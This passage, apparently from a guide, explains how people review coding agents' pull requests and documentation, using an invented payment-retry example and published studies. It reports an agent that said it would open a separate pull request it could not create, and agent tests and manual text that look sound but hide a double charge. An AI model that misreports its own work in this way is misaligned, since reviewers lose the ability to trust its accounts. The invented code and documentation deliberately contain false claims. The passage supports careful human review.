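Joel may have questions that no description covers. He could ask the agent, but its answers would be more generated text for him to check. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reproduces a strict rule for this from Ghostty, a terminal program: people who can't explain their changes without AI tools should not contribute.

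To meet such a rule, Hanna has to understand the change before she submits it, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. A team also can't let an agent open pull requests overnight unless a particular person takes responsibility for them in the morning. Even then, the rule can fail if that person pastes the reviewer's questions into a model and returns the output. Reviewers seem aware of this problem. For complicated logic, 70.9% would ask a human author for clarification, but only 50.0% would ask the person who prompted an AI system.

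The change also needs an owner after the merge. A sign-off accepts responsibility for submitting a change, but it doesn't commit anyone to maintaining it. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents said they would stop reviewing an AI-written pull request if its ownership was unclear, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. Naming a maintenance owner was no more popular for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, but interest in the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% for human-written changes to 33.9% for AI-written ones. Respondents apparently wanted someone to accept the job of maintaining the change, and naming an owner doesn't show that anyone has.

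Accepting the job of owner means promising future working hours, and occasional contributors can't credibly do that. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors were almost half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2% of the changes. A project that accepts their work has to provide the owner itself. Under the policy of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, contributors are responsible for the code they publish, and the maintainers are responsible for the code they merge and release.

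### What studies of descriptions have found

Better descriptions seem likely to make review faster, and some evidence supports this. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. More structured descriptions, with headings and lists, were associated with faster reviewer responses and shorter times to a final decision.

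But the comparison was between agents, and only OpenAI's Codex used headings and lists often. Codex also made smaller changes with fewer separate steps, so reviewers may have responded quickly because they had less to read. People merged or closed the median Codex pull request after 0.02 hours, or about one minute. Many of them had probably started the agent themselves and already seen its result, in which case the description hardly mattered. The researchers acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the association.

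Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, trained statistical models to predict which pull requests would be merged, using only information available when they were opened. The best models did very well, and some of the strongest predictors were features of the description, such as its length and whether it contained links or code blocks. These features did not include whether the description was true. The models were much worse at predicting how many comments a pull request would attract or how long it would wait, which may depend more on who is available to review.

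A description can also misstate what its diff does. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), by Gong and colleagues, finds that agents' pull requests with this mismatch are accepted less often. Reviewers may reject them because the description was misleading, or the agent may have misunderstood its task and written both a bad description and bad code that reviewers would have rejected anyway.

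To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give reviewers the same diff with different descriptions. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment that compares the diff alone with versions that add the prompt, a short rationale or the full session record. Until there are results, the main argument for good descriptions is that reviewers need information the diff doesn't contain. The argument for comparing the description with the diff is stronger, because the check takes little time and a false description can lead the reviewer to look in the wrong place.

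### What projects require

Hora and Robbes looked for rules on AI use in the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found them in 118. Of these policies, 78% permit AI help, 51% require contributors to disclose it and 74% require human involvement. The disclosure figure is slightly too high because it includes Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, whose policy only encourages disclosure.

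A few months later, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined a larger set of 281 policies, of which 83.3% permit AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Almost half (48.8%) require disclosure, and 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the change. The two studies cover different sets of projects, and the earlier one counted policies that discourage AI together with outright bans, so comparing them doesn't show that projects have become more permissive. The rules are still changing. Of 92 separate AI policy files that the researchers tracked, 84 date from 2026, and about half have already been revised.

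LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, permits AI help but asks contributors to label it with an "Assisted-by" line, as the Linux kernel does. Treude and Baltes quote the stated reason, that labelling "is intended to facilitate reviews". LLVM also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval.

Copyparty, a file-sharing server, forbids contributors from using AI when writing code. The policy's stated reason is that the program is "100% organic, free-range, human-written software". Better AI systems would not remove this objection, because it concerns how people make the software. LLVM's reason is practical and would be wrong if labels turned out not to help reviewers. Immich, a self-hosted photo library, also has a practical reason. It asks contributors not to submit AI-generated pull requests because its maintainers find that such code needs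 too much back-and-forth.

Banning AI-generated changes spares maintainers from judging how well each contributor supervised an AI system, but it also excludes good changes and depends on contributors' honesty. The Rust programming language project tries to keep the good ones by allowing AI-generated changes only under certain conditions. Contributors must disclose the AI use and agree on the change in advance, and the change must be noncritical, high-quality, well tested, and well reviewed. Reviewers may close without discussion any AI-generated change that doesn't meet these conditions. Some projects also limit how many proposals an outsider may have open at once.

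### Is disclosure worth requiring?

The best argument for disclosure is that it can show reviewers where to look first. If Joel knows that an agent wrote the sentence about retries and Hanna never checked the rest of the manual page, he or Nadia can start there. In a survey, 35.6% of respondents wanted AI-written pull requests to include a summary of which parts were generated and which a person had edited.

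A label that says only that AI was used helps reviewers much less. It doesn't show what anyone checked, and experiments on whether such labels change reviewers' decisions have had mixed results. ClickHouse, a database project, doesn't require disclosure because it considers AI a normal tool, like an editor or a keyboard. That argument is persuasive for a team where everyone uses an agent, since the label would appear on every pull request.

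Many rules are also vague about when contributors must disclose AI use. Hora and Robbes found policies that apply only to "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" use, which honest contributors can interpret differently. Projects also differ in what they require contributors to disclose. Of the requirements that Hora and colleagues recorded, 46% were for a description of the AI use and 32.8% for the name of the agent, but only 13% were for the extent of its use, which is probably the most useful detail for a reviewer.

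Disclosing AI use can also count against a contributor. If reviewers are as reluctant as the survey suggests, contributors who admit to using AI will face more questions than those who keep quiet, and a project usually can't prove who kept quiet. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, tries to reduce the incentive to keep quiet by promising not to penalize the use of AI tools. Its reviewers would have to keep that promise for it to work.

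The penalty is likely to be harshest for newcomers. Hanna's colleagues know her earlier work, but reviewers can judge an unknown contributor who discloses AI use only by the pull request. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents would give special handling to a one-off submission from a newcomer if they suspected AI assistance, and 33.1% would hold it to a stricter standard than work by established contributors. Some respondents said they now explain less and are blunter when a change looks AI-generated. If they guess wrong, a beginner who wrote the code by hand loses feedback that would have helped them improve.

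Hiding AI use would not protect newcomers, because reviewers already act on suspicion. Newcomers can also meet most of the respondents' demands. When respondents rated what makes a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible, 82.4% gave high importance to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile.

A fairer rule would base requirements on the risk of the change and apply them to every author. The surveyed reviewers nearly do this already for security-sensitive code, where they want an explanation from everyone. Under such a rule, reviewers could use the disclosure of AI use to decide where to look, but it would not raise the standard a proposal must meet. Whoever turns a proposal away should say what is missing and let the contributor add it and reopen the proposal.

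### Two descriptions of the retry change

Suppose the agent writes this description and Hanna submits it unread: "Improve payment reliability. This pull request makes the payment client more robust by increasing the maximum number of retries, and updates the documentation accordingly. All tests pass."

| Text | What Joel gets from it |
|---|---|
| "Improve payment reliability" | A hoped-for result, without the failure that Hanna wants to fix |
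| "increasing the maximum number of retries" | Less than the diff, which at least gives the numbers |
| "updates the documentation accordingly" | A false claim, since the manual still promises a maximum wait of 40 seconds |
| "All tests pass" | A true statement, but no test covers a payment that the provider takes and confirms late |

The description also leaves out who can answer questions, who will maintain the change and what the agent wrote. Hanna could replace it with a better one after reading the diff and the shop's logs.

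| Text | What Joel gets from it |
|---|---|
| "On Friday evening the provider was slow for 45 to 55 seconds at a time, and orders failed. The log is attached." | The problem, with evidence that he can open |
| "The client now retries up to five times instead of three. The longest wait rises from 40 to 60 seconds, and I have corrected the manual." | The whole scope, including the effect on customers |
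| "Each order must still lead to only one charge." | The condition that the change must not break |
| "The test with a provider that never responds passes. I could not confirm that the provider recognises repeated requests. Please don't approve this until one of us has." | The limit of the evidence, and the question he should spend his time on |
| "An agent changed the setting and the sentence about retries. I wrote the sentence about the 60-second wait and read the whole diff." | The extent of the AI use and of Hanna's own check |
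| "I can answer questions today and will watch the first busy evening. The payments team has agreed to maintain the setting after that." | A person to ask now and an owner for later |

The stronger description might take Hanna a quarter of an hour, most of it reading Friday's log. Joel still can't approve the change, but he knows what is missing. He should open the log too, because an agent could have written the sentence about Friday just as fluently without reading the log.

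## Reviewing a proposed code change

Joel confirms Hanna's account in Friday's log, then looks up her open question in the payment provider's documentation. The shop can attach a key, a string of characters that identifies the payment, to each request. If two requests carry the same key, the provider charges the card only once. The client sends no key, so the provider treats each retry as a separate payment.

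Hanna asks the agent to add keys. It returns a new version with the summary "Adds a unique key to every request so that retries are safe."

```diff
+ from uuid import uuid4
- MAX_RETRIES = 3
+ MAX_RETRIES = 5

  def charge(order, provider):
      for attempt in range(MAX_RETRIES + 1):
+         key = str(uuid4())
          try:
-             return provider.charge(order.id, order.total)
+             return provider.charge(order.id, order.total, key=key)
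          except Timeout:
              continue
      raise PaymentFailed(order.id)

+ def test_charge_succeeds_after_timeouts():
+     provider = FakeProvider(timeouts=2)
+     assert charge(ORDER, provider).paid
+     assert provider.requests == 3
```

`uuid4()` produces a new random key. `Timeout` marks the client's ten-second limit, after which the loop sends the request again. `FakeProvider` is the shop's stand-in for the real provider, and in this test it ignores the first two requests and accepts the third. All the old and new tests pass, but the change can still charge a customer twice.

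### What to check, and in what order

1. Decide what the change should do, before reading the agent's explanation.
2. Check that the change should exist.
3. Read the tests and ask whether they would fail if the code were wrong.
4. Trace inputs at the boundaries, such as an answer that arrives just too late.
5. Look for what is missing.
6. Check permissions, data handling and new outside packages.
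7. Run it.
8. Accept, edit or reject.

The order of the checks depends on how much effort each takes and what harm it can do if done too early. The reviewer forms an expectation first because it is hard to go back to having no opinion after reading a fluent explanation. Asking whether the change should exist takes a few minutes and may make the rest of the review unnecessary. The tests come before the code because they are usually shorter and show what the code's author thought it had to do. The security check comes before running the code because a malicious package can do damage as soon as someone installs it. The earlier checks also suggest which cases to try when running the code.

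This is a practical argument, and a team may have good reasons to vary the order. The whole list takes a minute for a one-word correction. A reviewer can stop at the first serious failure, since there is little point in checking the data handling of a change that nobody needs.

### Before reading the code

Joel restates Hanna's condition in his own words, that one order leads to one charge no matter how late the provider answers. He adds from the documentation that this requires the code to use the same key for every retry of a payment as for the first attempt.

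If Joel had started with the agent's summary, he would probably have checked that every request had a unique key and moved on. The keys are there, but the summary's claim that they make retries safe is false. Joel needs his own idea of what "safe" means to notice the error.

Next, Joel asks whether more retries are the right fix. Five retries would probably have outlasted Friday's delays and saved those orders, but customers would have waited longer. The shop could instead ask the provider what happened to the original request. That might be a better design, but it would take more work, and Joel decides that retries with proper keys are good enough for now. If he had decided otherwise, he should have told Hanna then, without reading the code.

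Maintainers sometimes reject correct changes. Watanabe and colleagues examined 92 Claude Code pull requests that maintainers had closed without merging. One was technically correct but didn't address the performance bottleneck that mattered. In 12.0% of the 92, the project had already chosen a different solution.

Reviewers seem to ask about purpose less often when an agent wrote the code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Questions meant to understand the change made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code, but 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers also wrote more comments on agent-written code that only gave an instruction, without asking anything or naming a weakness (32.6% against 11.7%). They may expect less from an agent's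 answer. But a reviewer still needs to know the purpose of the change, and Joel can ask Hanna.

### Would the tests fail if the code were wrong?

A test is evidence only if some plausible mistake would make it fail. Joel can check this in two ways, each taking a few minutes.

The reviewer can run the new test on the old code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses this check in a benchmark described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). In that benchmark, an agent's tests count as meaningful only if they fail on the original, unrepaired program. The agent's payment test can't show that the change achieved anything, because it also passes on the old client, which already allowed three retries and so reached the third request.

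The reviewer can also break the new code on purpose. If he deletes the key, the test still passes, because the stand-in ignores keys. Programmers call this mutation testing, and software can automate it by introducing many small faults and counting how many the tests catch.

Catching planted faults is still a fairly low standard for tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checks whether the tests that agents write catch planted faults and whether they meet a list of requirements modelled on professional review. Even the strongest model's tests passed the fault check more often than the requirements check. The models differed most in how comprehensively they tested, so a reviewer should ask which situations the tests leave out as well as whether the existing tests work.

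The payment tests leave out the important case, a timeout after the payment has gone through. The agent assumed that a timeout meant no payment had happened, which would make a new key for each attempt harmless. The stand-in for the provider reflects the same assumption, since it times out without doing anything. However often the test is run, it therefore shows only that the code matches the agent's assumption about the provider.

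People who test their own code can make the same mistake. The remedy is to take at least one test from another source, and Joel can use the sentence he wrote before reading the diff.

### Following a payment past the time limit

To trace an input, the reviewer picks a case and works out, line by line, what the code does with it. The useful cases are close to a limit where the code's behaviour changes. The payment client's tests cover the easy cases, an answer after two seconds and no answer at all, so Joel traces an answer that arrives shortly after the ten-second limit.

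| Time | Client | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Creates key A and sends the request | Starts work on the payment |
| 9 seconds | Waits | Takes the money |
| 10 seconds | Gives up, creates key B and sends the request again | Has no payment on record under key B, so starts a new one |
| 12 seconds | Waits for the answer to key B | Answers key A, too late for the client to use |
| 15 seconds | Reports a successful payment | Takes the money again and answers key B |

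This step shows that the line that creates the key is inside the loop, so each retry looks like a new payment. The customer sees one confirmation but pays twice, and nothing in the shop's own software shows that anything went wrong.

Joel should try the other limits too. Five retries mean six requests, which matches the 60-second wait that Hanna calculated. A declined card produces a response, so the client rightly stops. If the connection breaks before the request reaches the provider, the client should retry. But the client can't distinguish that case from one where the provider took the payment and confirmed it late, so the code has to be correct for both.

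Real agents have made similar mistakes. In the Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied, the bug fixes made before merging typically improved error handling. In one case, the agent's code logged a warning when a file operation failed and then continued. A revision made the program stop instead, because it might otherwise have continued with corrupted data. The researchers describe the agent's approach as optimistic because it often failed to distinguish recoverable errors from unrecoverable ones. They didn't count how common this was, and the code dates from early 2025. Still, *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists inadequate error handling among the problems that a patch can have even when it passes every test, so error handling is a sensible thing to check.

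### Looking for what is missing

A diff shows only changed lines, so the reviewer has to search for lines that should have changed but didn't. Joel searches the repository for `MAX_RETRIES`. If the refund code uses it, the shop will now also retry refunds five times without a key, and some customers could get refunded twice. The reviewer has to search the manual in the same way, and checking its text is a separate job.

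The revisions in Watanabe and colleagues' sample suggest also checking for gaps in tests, housekeeping and features. Of 214 agent pull requests that changed between submission and merging, 16.4% needed work on tests, including one that had added support for a type of graphics hardware without any tests of it. In 21.0%, someone did housekeeping, such as raising a version number the agent had overlooked. Revisions added features to 15.4%. In one of these, the agent had built a tool for commenting on code that handled only single lines, and a later revision added comments on several lines at once.

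Some omissions can wait until after the merge. Joel can ask for the refund code to have its own setting now and postpone improving the log message. He should write down what he postpones, since otherwise whoever maintains the client later won't know that he considered it.

### Access, data and packages

The random key contains no customer information, which matters because the provider and several logs will store it. An agent could easily have built the key from the customer's email address instead, and the tests would still have passed. `uuid4` comes with Python, so the change adds no outside package.

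When a change adds a package, the reviewer should confirm that it exists under exactly that name, that somebody maintains it, and that the team needs it. Changes to login rules, passwords or the files that control automated workflows deserve the same attention, even if they are only one line long. These changes are also the easiest to route to a specialist, because a program can recognise the file names.

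### Running it

Joel turns his sentence into a test. He extends the stand-in so it can take the money, respond too late, and recognise a key it has already received.

```python
def test_late_answer_leads_to_one_charge():
    provider = FakeProvider(late_answers=1)
    charge(ORDER, provider)
    assert provider.charges == 1
```

The test fails on the agent's version, which makes two charges. It also fails on the old client, as a useful test of this change should. Joel now has a failure that Hanna can reproduce, which is more convincing than his reading of the loop.

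However, the stand-in only reflects how the shop thinks the provider behaves, and Joel's version could be wrong as well. If the provider offers a test system that moves no real money, he should run the same case there once. Running the program also reveals problems that are hard to see in a diff, such as a payment page that stops showing progress after 30 seconds.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

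The payment client example is invented, but there is good evidence that real patches can pass their tests and still not be fit to merge. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past problems from such projects, with solutions graded by running tests. The models that wrote them were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

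The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for some inconsistency in their judgment. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without identifying them, and the maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Without this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were a third to a half of their test-passing rates.

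METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others damaged unrelated code. The most serious group passed the tests but didn't solve the problem or contained bugs. The agent's payment client would belong in this group. Comparing models, METR found that Claude Opus 4 mostly turned patches that would have failed the tests into patches with only quality problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

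The conditions differed from ordinary review in ways that both helped and hurt the agents. The maintainers had no automated checks, though they knew that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, but each agent had only one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism. METR says it isn't claiming that the models were incapable of producing mergeable code. The study supports a narrower conclusion, which is enough for Joel, that a first submission still needs human review even when it passes its tests.

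It is much less clear whether half is still the right figure. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or anything later.

Cognition's FrontierCode does cover those three, but it measures something different. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for it and defined what they would merge. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These are a vendor's figures for deliberately difficult work, partly graded by an AI model, so they can't be used to update METR's rejection rate. They are also out of date, because Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

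One task required the agent to route all warnings through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the same output. The program behaved correctly, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer treated this quality problem as a reason to refuse the patch, and a test of present behaviour couldn't have found it.

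### What reviewers write about agents' changes

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, collected 19,450 review comments on 3,177 pull requests by five coding agents. They derived twelve themes and had a language model assign one to each comment, which worked for 19,007 of them.

| Theme | Share of comments | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
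| Features and correctness | 38.5% | Logic, new functions, whether the code does its job |
| Restructuring | 14% | Unused or repeated code, simplification |
| Documentation | 11.4% | Guides, change logs, typing errors |
| Style | 10.3% | Names, formatting, consistency |
| Undoing changes | 10% | Restoring files or lines the agent changed |
| Tests | About 5% | Missing or weak checks |
| Packages and imports | 3.3% | Dependencies and their versions |
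| Security | 2.9% | Passwords, permissions, attacks |
| Build and configuration | 2.5% | Default settings, scripts |
| Performance | About 1% | Speed and memory |
| Automated workflows | 0.6% | Test and release pipelines |
| Command-line tools | Very few | Developer utilities |

Correctness comes first by a wide margin, but its share can't be compared directly with the 14% of comments about defects at Microsoft in 2013, because Haider and Zimmermann's largest theme also includes suggestions about features. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) also points out that there is no comparison group of human-written pull requests. The share of comments asking to undo a change is more useful. It was one in ten, which suggests that agents often change more than the task requires.

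The themes also differed between accepted and rejected pull requests. Security was the main theme in 5.59% of rejected pull requests and 3.05% of accepted ones, and the gap was similar for build problems. Documentation was the main theme in 12.48% of accepted pull requests but only 6.42% of rejected ones. Reviewers probably bother to correct the wording of a change when they already intend to merge it. Haider and Zimmermann made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The language model also disagreed with the human annotator on about a fifth of the comments they both labelled.

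The pull requests in this study came from a collection of 33,596, of which fewer than one in ten had usable comments attached to lines of code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also reports a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human-written ones. When they did intervene, they mostly gave guidance on the project's conventions and context. A table of comments can show a reviewer where others found problems, but it doesn't cover changes that nobody discussed.

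Watanabe and colleagues classified the changes people made when revising pull requests. Besides the bug fixes and documentation, 27.1% of the revised pull requests needed restructuring, 23.4% needed style changes, and only 1.4% needed performance improvements. A team can avoid some of these revisions by writing its conventions into a file that the agent reads before each task, so that Joel doesn't have to spend time correcting the order of import lines.

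### Choosing between accepting, editing and rejecting

Joel can't accept the agent's version, because a test now shows that it charges customers twice. He can repair it himself, reject it, or ask the agent to revise it.

**Editing.** The repair looks trivial. Joel moves one line out of the loop, so that every attempt uses the same key:

```diff
+     key = str(uuid4())
      for attempt in range(MAX_RETRIES + 1):
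-         key = str(uuid4())
```

Joel's test passes, but he has now written part of the change, and he is no better placed to find the gaps in his own thinking than the agent was to find gaps in its own. Suppose a colleague from payments reads his version and asks what happens after the sixth timeout. The client reports that the payment has failed, the customer presses "Pay" again, and the function creates a new key. If the provider took the money the first time, the customer still pays twice. The shop needs to store the key with the order so that a second press reuses it.

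Joel knew the code, had found the original fault and had tested his repair, but still missed this. Anyone who edits a proposal should therefore have someone else review the edited lines before the merge. GitHub can enforce this with the setting that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push. Without that setting, Joel could approve his own repair, and the pull request would look as if two parties had agreed on the code.

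Editing makes most sense when the problem is small, the reviewer is sure of the fix and a second reader is available. It also avoids having to explain a one-line correction that is quicker to make.

If a change takes the wrong approach, repairing its details wastes time, and it makes more sense to reject it. Suppose Joel had concluded that the shop's code should check with the provider about the original payment instead of sending it again. Almost none of the diff would still be useful. He could close the pull request with one sentence giving the reason and another describing what he would accept.

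Even when an agent's code nearly works, the amount it has already written is no reason to keep any of it, because the agent can't become discouraged and can produce another version in minutes. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues cite a survey in which about 30% of people whose contributions a project had not accepted said the experience had discouraged them. The person who submitted the agent's code may still care, especially a newcomer who has spent an evening on it.

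A reviewer's reason for rejecting a change matters more than the rejection itself. Watanabe and colleagues examined 92 rejected pull requests and found that 64.1% had been closed without explanation. Sometimes the person who closed the pull request had also started the agent and needed no explanation. Otherwise, without a stated reason, the next attempt may well repeat the mistake, and another reviewer will have to find it again.

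Joel could reasonably ask the agent for a revision. The approach is sound, but the fix now requires changing more than one line because storing the key involves the order database. He should describe the behaviour he wants and include his failing test, along with a test for the customer who pays again. If he dictates the fix instead, the agent will probably implement it, including any mistakes he made.

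Joel will then have a new change to review. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, the lines changed while revising an agent's pull request typically amounted to 94.3% of the size of the original submission. The figure for human-written pull requests was 121.1%, so large revisions are normal in general. An agent helped write the revisions in 41.1% of the agent pull requests that were revised. Joel should therefore read the whole new diff, not only the lines he complained about. An agent that has to satisfy two new tests may also alter something that was correct before.

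Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more comments per conversation when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed other people's. This is a small increase, from an average of 1.76, and amounts to about one extra comment in every five conversations. The difference in results was larger. The first round of comments led directly to a lasting change in the code 47.6% of the time for human-written code, but only 17.5% of the time for agent-written code. Part of that gap may come from pull requests that were never merged, because Zhong and colleagues count a change only if it reaches the shared version. The agent sample is also small, at 6,519 of the 278,790 conversations.

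In one of those conversations, which ran to 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, and said it couldn't create pull requests only when the reviewer asked where the new one was. Joel can avoid this by asking Hanna to handle the revision, since she knows what the agent has permission to do.

Joel should also decide in advance how many rounds of revision he will allow. If a second revision still fails his tests, the agent may be missing something that another comment won't supply. Hanna can then write the code herself or start again with a better description of the task. Joel keeps the two tests either way.

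## Reviewing a proposed documentation change

The agent's next version stores the payment key with the order, and both of Joel's tests pass. The agent has also rewritten the manual's passage on slow payments, which Nadia from customer support has to review:

```diff
- If the provider does not answer, the client retries up to three times.
- No customer waits longer than 40 seconds.
- After a failed payment, check the provider's records before you take the order again.
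+ If the provider does not answer, the client retries up to five times.
+ The customer waits at most 60 seconds for a result.
+ If the customer presses "Pay" again, the client reuses the key of the first attempt.
+ The provider charges each key only once, however late the second request arrives.
+ If the customer sees "Payment failed", the provider has taken no money.
```

The last sentence is false. After the sixth timeout the client reports a failure, but the provider may have taken the money and answered too late. The tests can't reveal this because they run only the program.

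### Why documentation needs its own check

A false sentence in documentation does harm only when someone acts on it, often far from the page itself. A support worker who believes the provider has taken no money will tell a caller to place a new order. That order gets a new key, so the provider charges the customer again. Anyone who investigates will probably start with the payment client, which is working as Joel intended.

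AI systems also use the manual. If the shop runs a chatbot that answers from it, the chatbot may repeat the false sentence to every customer who asks. A coding agent that later searches the repository could treat the sentence as fact and write code that cancels failed orders without checking for a charge. Many teams also keep a file of conventions for their agents, and an error there could affect every later task.

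The writing gives Nadia little help in spotting unsupported claims. A colleague who didn't know what happens after the sixth timeout would probably ask or leave the point out. An agent can make up an answer and write it as fluently as the sentences it based on the code. People also tend to trust automated output too readily.

Reviewers also seem to regard documentation as low-risk, since respondents in Rahman and colleagues' survey would readily accept it without an explanation. That is reasonable for a spelling correction, but less so for Nadia's passage, which instructs staff on what to do about a customer's money.

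### Faults to look for

These invented examples could all appear in the shop's manual.

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented option | "Set `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` to change the ten-second limit." Many payment clients have such a setting, but the shop's doesn't. | Search the code for the name |
| Behaviour from another version | Refund instructions that mention a button the provider removed last year | Follow the steps in the version the shop uses |
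| Dropped warning | The deleted line about checking the provider's records | Read every deletion |
| Correct sentence in the wrong place | "The client retries up to five times" in the chapter on refunds, which have their own limit | Read the whole page, with its headings |
| Intended behaviour described as actual | "The client charges each order only once." Hanna wrote this as a requirement, and the agent's first version broke it. | Test the behaviour, or find the code that produces it |

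People make these mistakes too. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Aghajani and colleagues sorted 878 discussions and changes concerning documentation into 162 types of problem. Outdated, incomplete and inconsistent information was common. These problems predate coding agents, so a reviewer can't assume that the old text on a page is right and check only the agent's additions.

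A dropped warning is particularly easy to miss because the new page reads well without it. The agent may have removed the warning because it seemed redundant next to the new statement that no money had left the customer's account. The deletion would make sense if that statement were true.

### Checking one claim at a time

The reviewer first splits the text into claims that could each be false on their own. A single sentence often contains several. "The client retries up to five times, so no customer waits longer than 60 seconds" contains a retry limit, a maximum wait, and the claim that the maximum wait follows from the retry limit. If the client paused between attempts, the retry limit could be right and the maximum wait wrong.

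Each claim then needs a source outside the proposed text. The code is the best source for what the program does. A specification, such as the provider's documentation, shows what another party has promised. For a policy, such as whether support may offer a refund by phone, the source is usually a person with the authority to decide. The agent's summary doesn't count, because it may repeat a misunderstanding in the proposed text. Code comments are weak evidence too, since they often aren't updated when the code changes, as Yamasaki and colleagues mention, citing earlier research.

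Nadia lists the claims and checks what she can. Joel takes the ones that require reading code.

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The client retries up to five times | The limit in the code, and the test with a provider that never responds | True |
| The customer waits at most 60 seconds for a result | Six requests of ten seconds each; Joel timed a run | True |
| A second press of "Pay" reuses the first key | Joel's test for the customer who pays again | True |
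| The provider charges each key only once, however late the second request arrives | The provider's documentation confirms the single charge but gives no time limit | Unsupported |
| "Payment failed" means that the provider has taken no money | Joel's test with a late response shows a charge that the client can't see | False |

The unsupported claim may well be true, but a provider could delete old keys after a day, and a customer who returned the next evening to an order that appeared unpaid would then pay twice. Nadia can ask the provider, or she can cut the words "however late the second request arrives" and publish what the documentation confirms. She shouldn't soften the claim to "usually", because nobody has evidence for that either.

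Sometimes the code doesn't match the specification. If the shop had promised customers a maximum wait of 40 seconds, Nadia couldn't fix the problem by writing "60" in the manual. The manual would match the program, but the program would still break the promise, so Mira would have to decide whether to change the program or the promise.

The reviewer should run every example exactly as it appears on the page, preferably on a machine without the author's settings. If the page describes buttons instead of commands, someone should follow the steps as written, preferably a new colleague, because an experienced user may supply a missing step without noticing.

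Nadia checks what happened to each piece of deleted information. The three-retry limit and the 40-second wait are out of date. The instruction to check the provider's records is still necessary but has no replacement, so she restores it in place of the false sentence: "If the customer sees 'Payment failed', the provider may still have taken the money. Check its records before you take the order again."

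The page also has to describe the release that its readers are using. Suppose the manual's website updates as soon as someone merges the change, but the new payment client doesn't reach customers until Thursday. Until then, the page would describe a client that customers don't have. Hanna can delay publication or put the version number on the page. If she rolls back the release, she has to roll back the manual too.

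Nadia and Joel may need twenty minutes to check five claims. A new forty-page manual could contain several hundred, and checking them all may take longer than writing the manual by hand. A team could ask for a shorter text, or require the agent to name the file and line behind each claim. Those references speed up the search, but someone has to open them, because an agent can cite a real line that doesn't support the sentence. If there still isn't time to check everything, the team should start with claims about money, lost data, security and commands that readers will copy, and leave the unchecked pages unpublished.

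### How much of agents' documentation people change

In AIDev projects with more than 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, Yamasaki and colleagues found 1,478 documentation pull requests by agents and 519 by people. We can't infer from these counts that agents write three times as much documentation as people, because the tables the researchers selected from contained 33,596 agent pull requests and only 6,618 human ones, and AIDev leaves out projects where no agent has opened a pull request.

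Of the agents' documentation pull requests, 29.0% touched no documentation file, compared with 16.6% of those by people. Some of these changes may have had the wrong label, which matters if a project gives documentation a lighter review. But the study identified documentation by file type and location, such as names ending in `.md` or folders called `docs`, so a pull request that corrected only code comments would count as touching no documentation. A team that routes changes by risk should look at the files in the diff and ignore the label.

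The study has much less evidence on what people did afterwards. The researchers found 119 files in which a commit (a saved set of changes) by an agent was followed by one from a person. In 17 of these files, the person deleted more lines than the agent had added. In the other 102, an average of 86.8% of the agent's added lines remained.

That 86.8% isn't the share of agents' edits that people accept, although the paper's introduction presents it that way. The calculation leaves out the 17 files with the heaviest deletions and every file that no person edited afterwards. It also compares totals, so some of the deleted lines may have been older text that the agent didn't write.

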